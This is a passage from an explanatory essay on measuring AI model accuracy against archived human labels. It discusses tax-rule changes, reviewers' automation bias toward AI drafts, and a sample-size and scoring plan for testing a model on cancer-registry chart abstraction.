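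The problem with new records is that people have had less time to find mistakes in them. The IRS generally has three years to examine a return, and taxpayers generally have about as long to claim a refund by amending one. A return filed this spring is very unlikely to be in a model's training data, but its label has been open to correction for only a few months.

The rules may also have changed. From 2025 to 2028, many US workers can deduct up to $25,000 of tips. A waitress with the same wages and tips in 2024 and 2025 could owe different amounts, and both labels would be right. As with tariff codes, the prompt has to specify which year's rules apply. Recalculating old returns under current law would also make a useful test, but professionals wouldn't have checked the new answers.

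### Labels that began as AI drafts

More and more archives will contain answers that an AI system drafted and a person approved, as in the Thrive and OpenAI tax system. According to the IRS alert, practitioners must thoroughly review AI-generated work, but that requirement doesn't show how many errors they catch.

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong in the main set of 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

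Accountants and abstractors may do better or worse, because their work is different and they often have more time. But people also approve each other's mistakes, as the federal food-assistance reviewers did with the states' findings.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong, and reviewers correct half of the wrong ones. The archive then has 40 wrong labels. If the same model is tested on the archive and gives the same answers, it will match 960 labels and score 96%, although its true accuracy is 92%. A perfect model would also score 96%, because it would disagree with the 40 wrong labels.

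Archives should record who or what produced the first answer to each item. If an organization has no labels from before it started using AI, people can answer a sample of the items without seeing the draft. The organization can also put known errors into some practice drafts and count how many its reviewers catch.

### A plan for a cancer registry

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model can answer four questions for its cancer registry: the patient's date of birth, the date of diagnosis, the site of the tumor and whether the cancer came back. The hospital runs the model on its own computers, so it can leave the dates in the charts.

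The evaluator first sorts the records by how much checking they received. The best are those that two people abstracted independently, then those that a second person reviewed after seeing the first answer, then those that only one person abstracted. Answers drafted by AI go in a separate group. If the registry chose charts for double abstraction at random, the evaluator can use them directly. If it chose charts that looked odd, the test would be harder than ordinary work, so it would be better to draw charts at random from the whole archive and pay two people to abstract each one independently.

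The next step is a pilot with 50 charts. Two abstractors answer the four questions independently, without seeing the registry's entry or the model's answer. If they agree on 45 of the 50 tumor sites, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. That estimate is too rough to publish, but the five disagreements are worth reading closely because some will show that the question needs a clearer rule, and others may show that the chart supports two answers. This stage will probably need plenty of time, since only 2 of the 14 abstraction tasks that Sivaraman and colleagues' clinicians defined worked without significant revision.

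Before running the model on the main test, the evaluator writes down what counts as correct and how heavily to penalize a mistake. The penalties below are invented and measured in minutes of staff time. The penalty for declining to answer is 10 minutes, because an abstractor then has to find the answer.

| Question | Counts as correct | Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
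| Date of birth | Exact date | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Date of diagnosis | Within 30 days | 40 minutes | 75% |
| Tumor site | Same organ | 60 minutes | 83% |
| Whether the cancer returned | Exact answer | 240 minutes | 96% |

The last column gives the confidence at which answering loses as much time on average as declining. For the tumor site, a 17% chance of losing 60 minutes is an average loss of about 10 minutes, the same as for declining. The evaluator should give the model these thresholds.

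The number of charts depends on how precise the scores have to be. For an accuracy of p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 items and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. If the 400 items were split evenly among the four questions, each question would have 100 items and a margin of 5.9 points. To get a margin of about 3 points on every question, the evaluator needs answers to all four questions for each of 400 charts.

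Taking many answers from a few charts would be cheaper but less informative, because a confusing chart tends to cause several mistakes. A registry with ten questions could get 400 answers from 40 charts. If answers from the same chart had a correlation of 0.1, those 400 would be as informative as about 210 independent answers, and the margin of error would rise to 4 points.

Measuring recall on recurrences requires extra charts. If the cancer returned in 10% of patients, a random sample of 400 charts would include only about 40 recurrences, and the margin of error on a recall of 90% would be about 9 percentage points. The evaluator can add patients with a recorded recurrence and give them less weight in the overall score. The random charts have to stay in the test because only they can include recurrences that the registry missed.

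The evaluator then freezes the charts, runs the model once and has an expert recheck the disagreements along with a random sample of the agreements. The report should have a separate line for each question showing the model's accuracy, how often it declined to answer, how serious its mistakes were and how often the two abstractors agreed.
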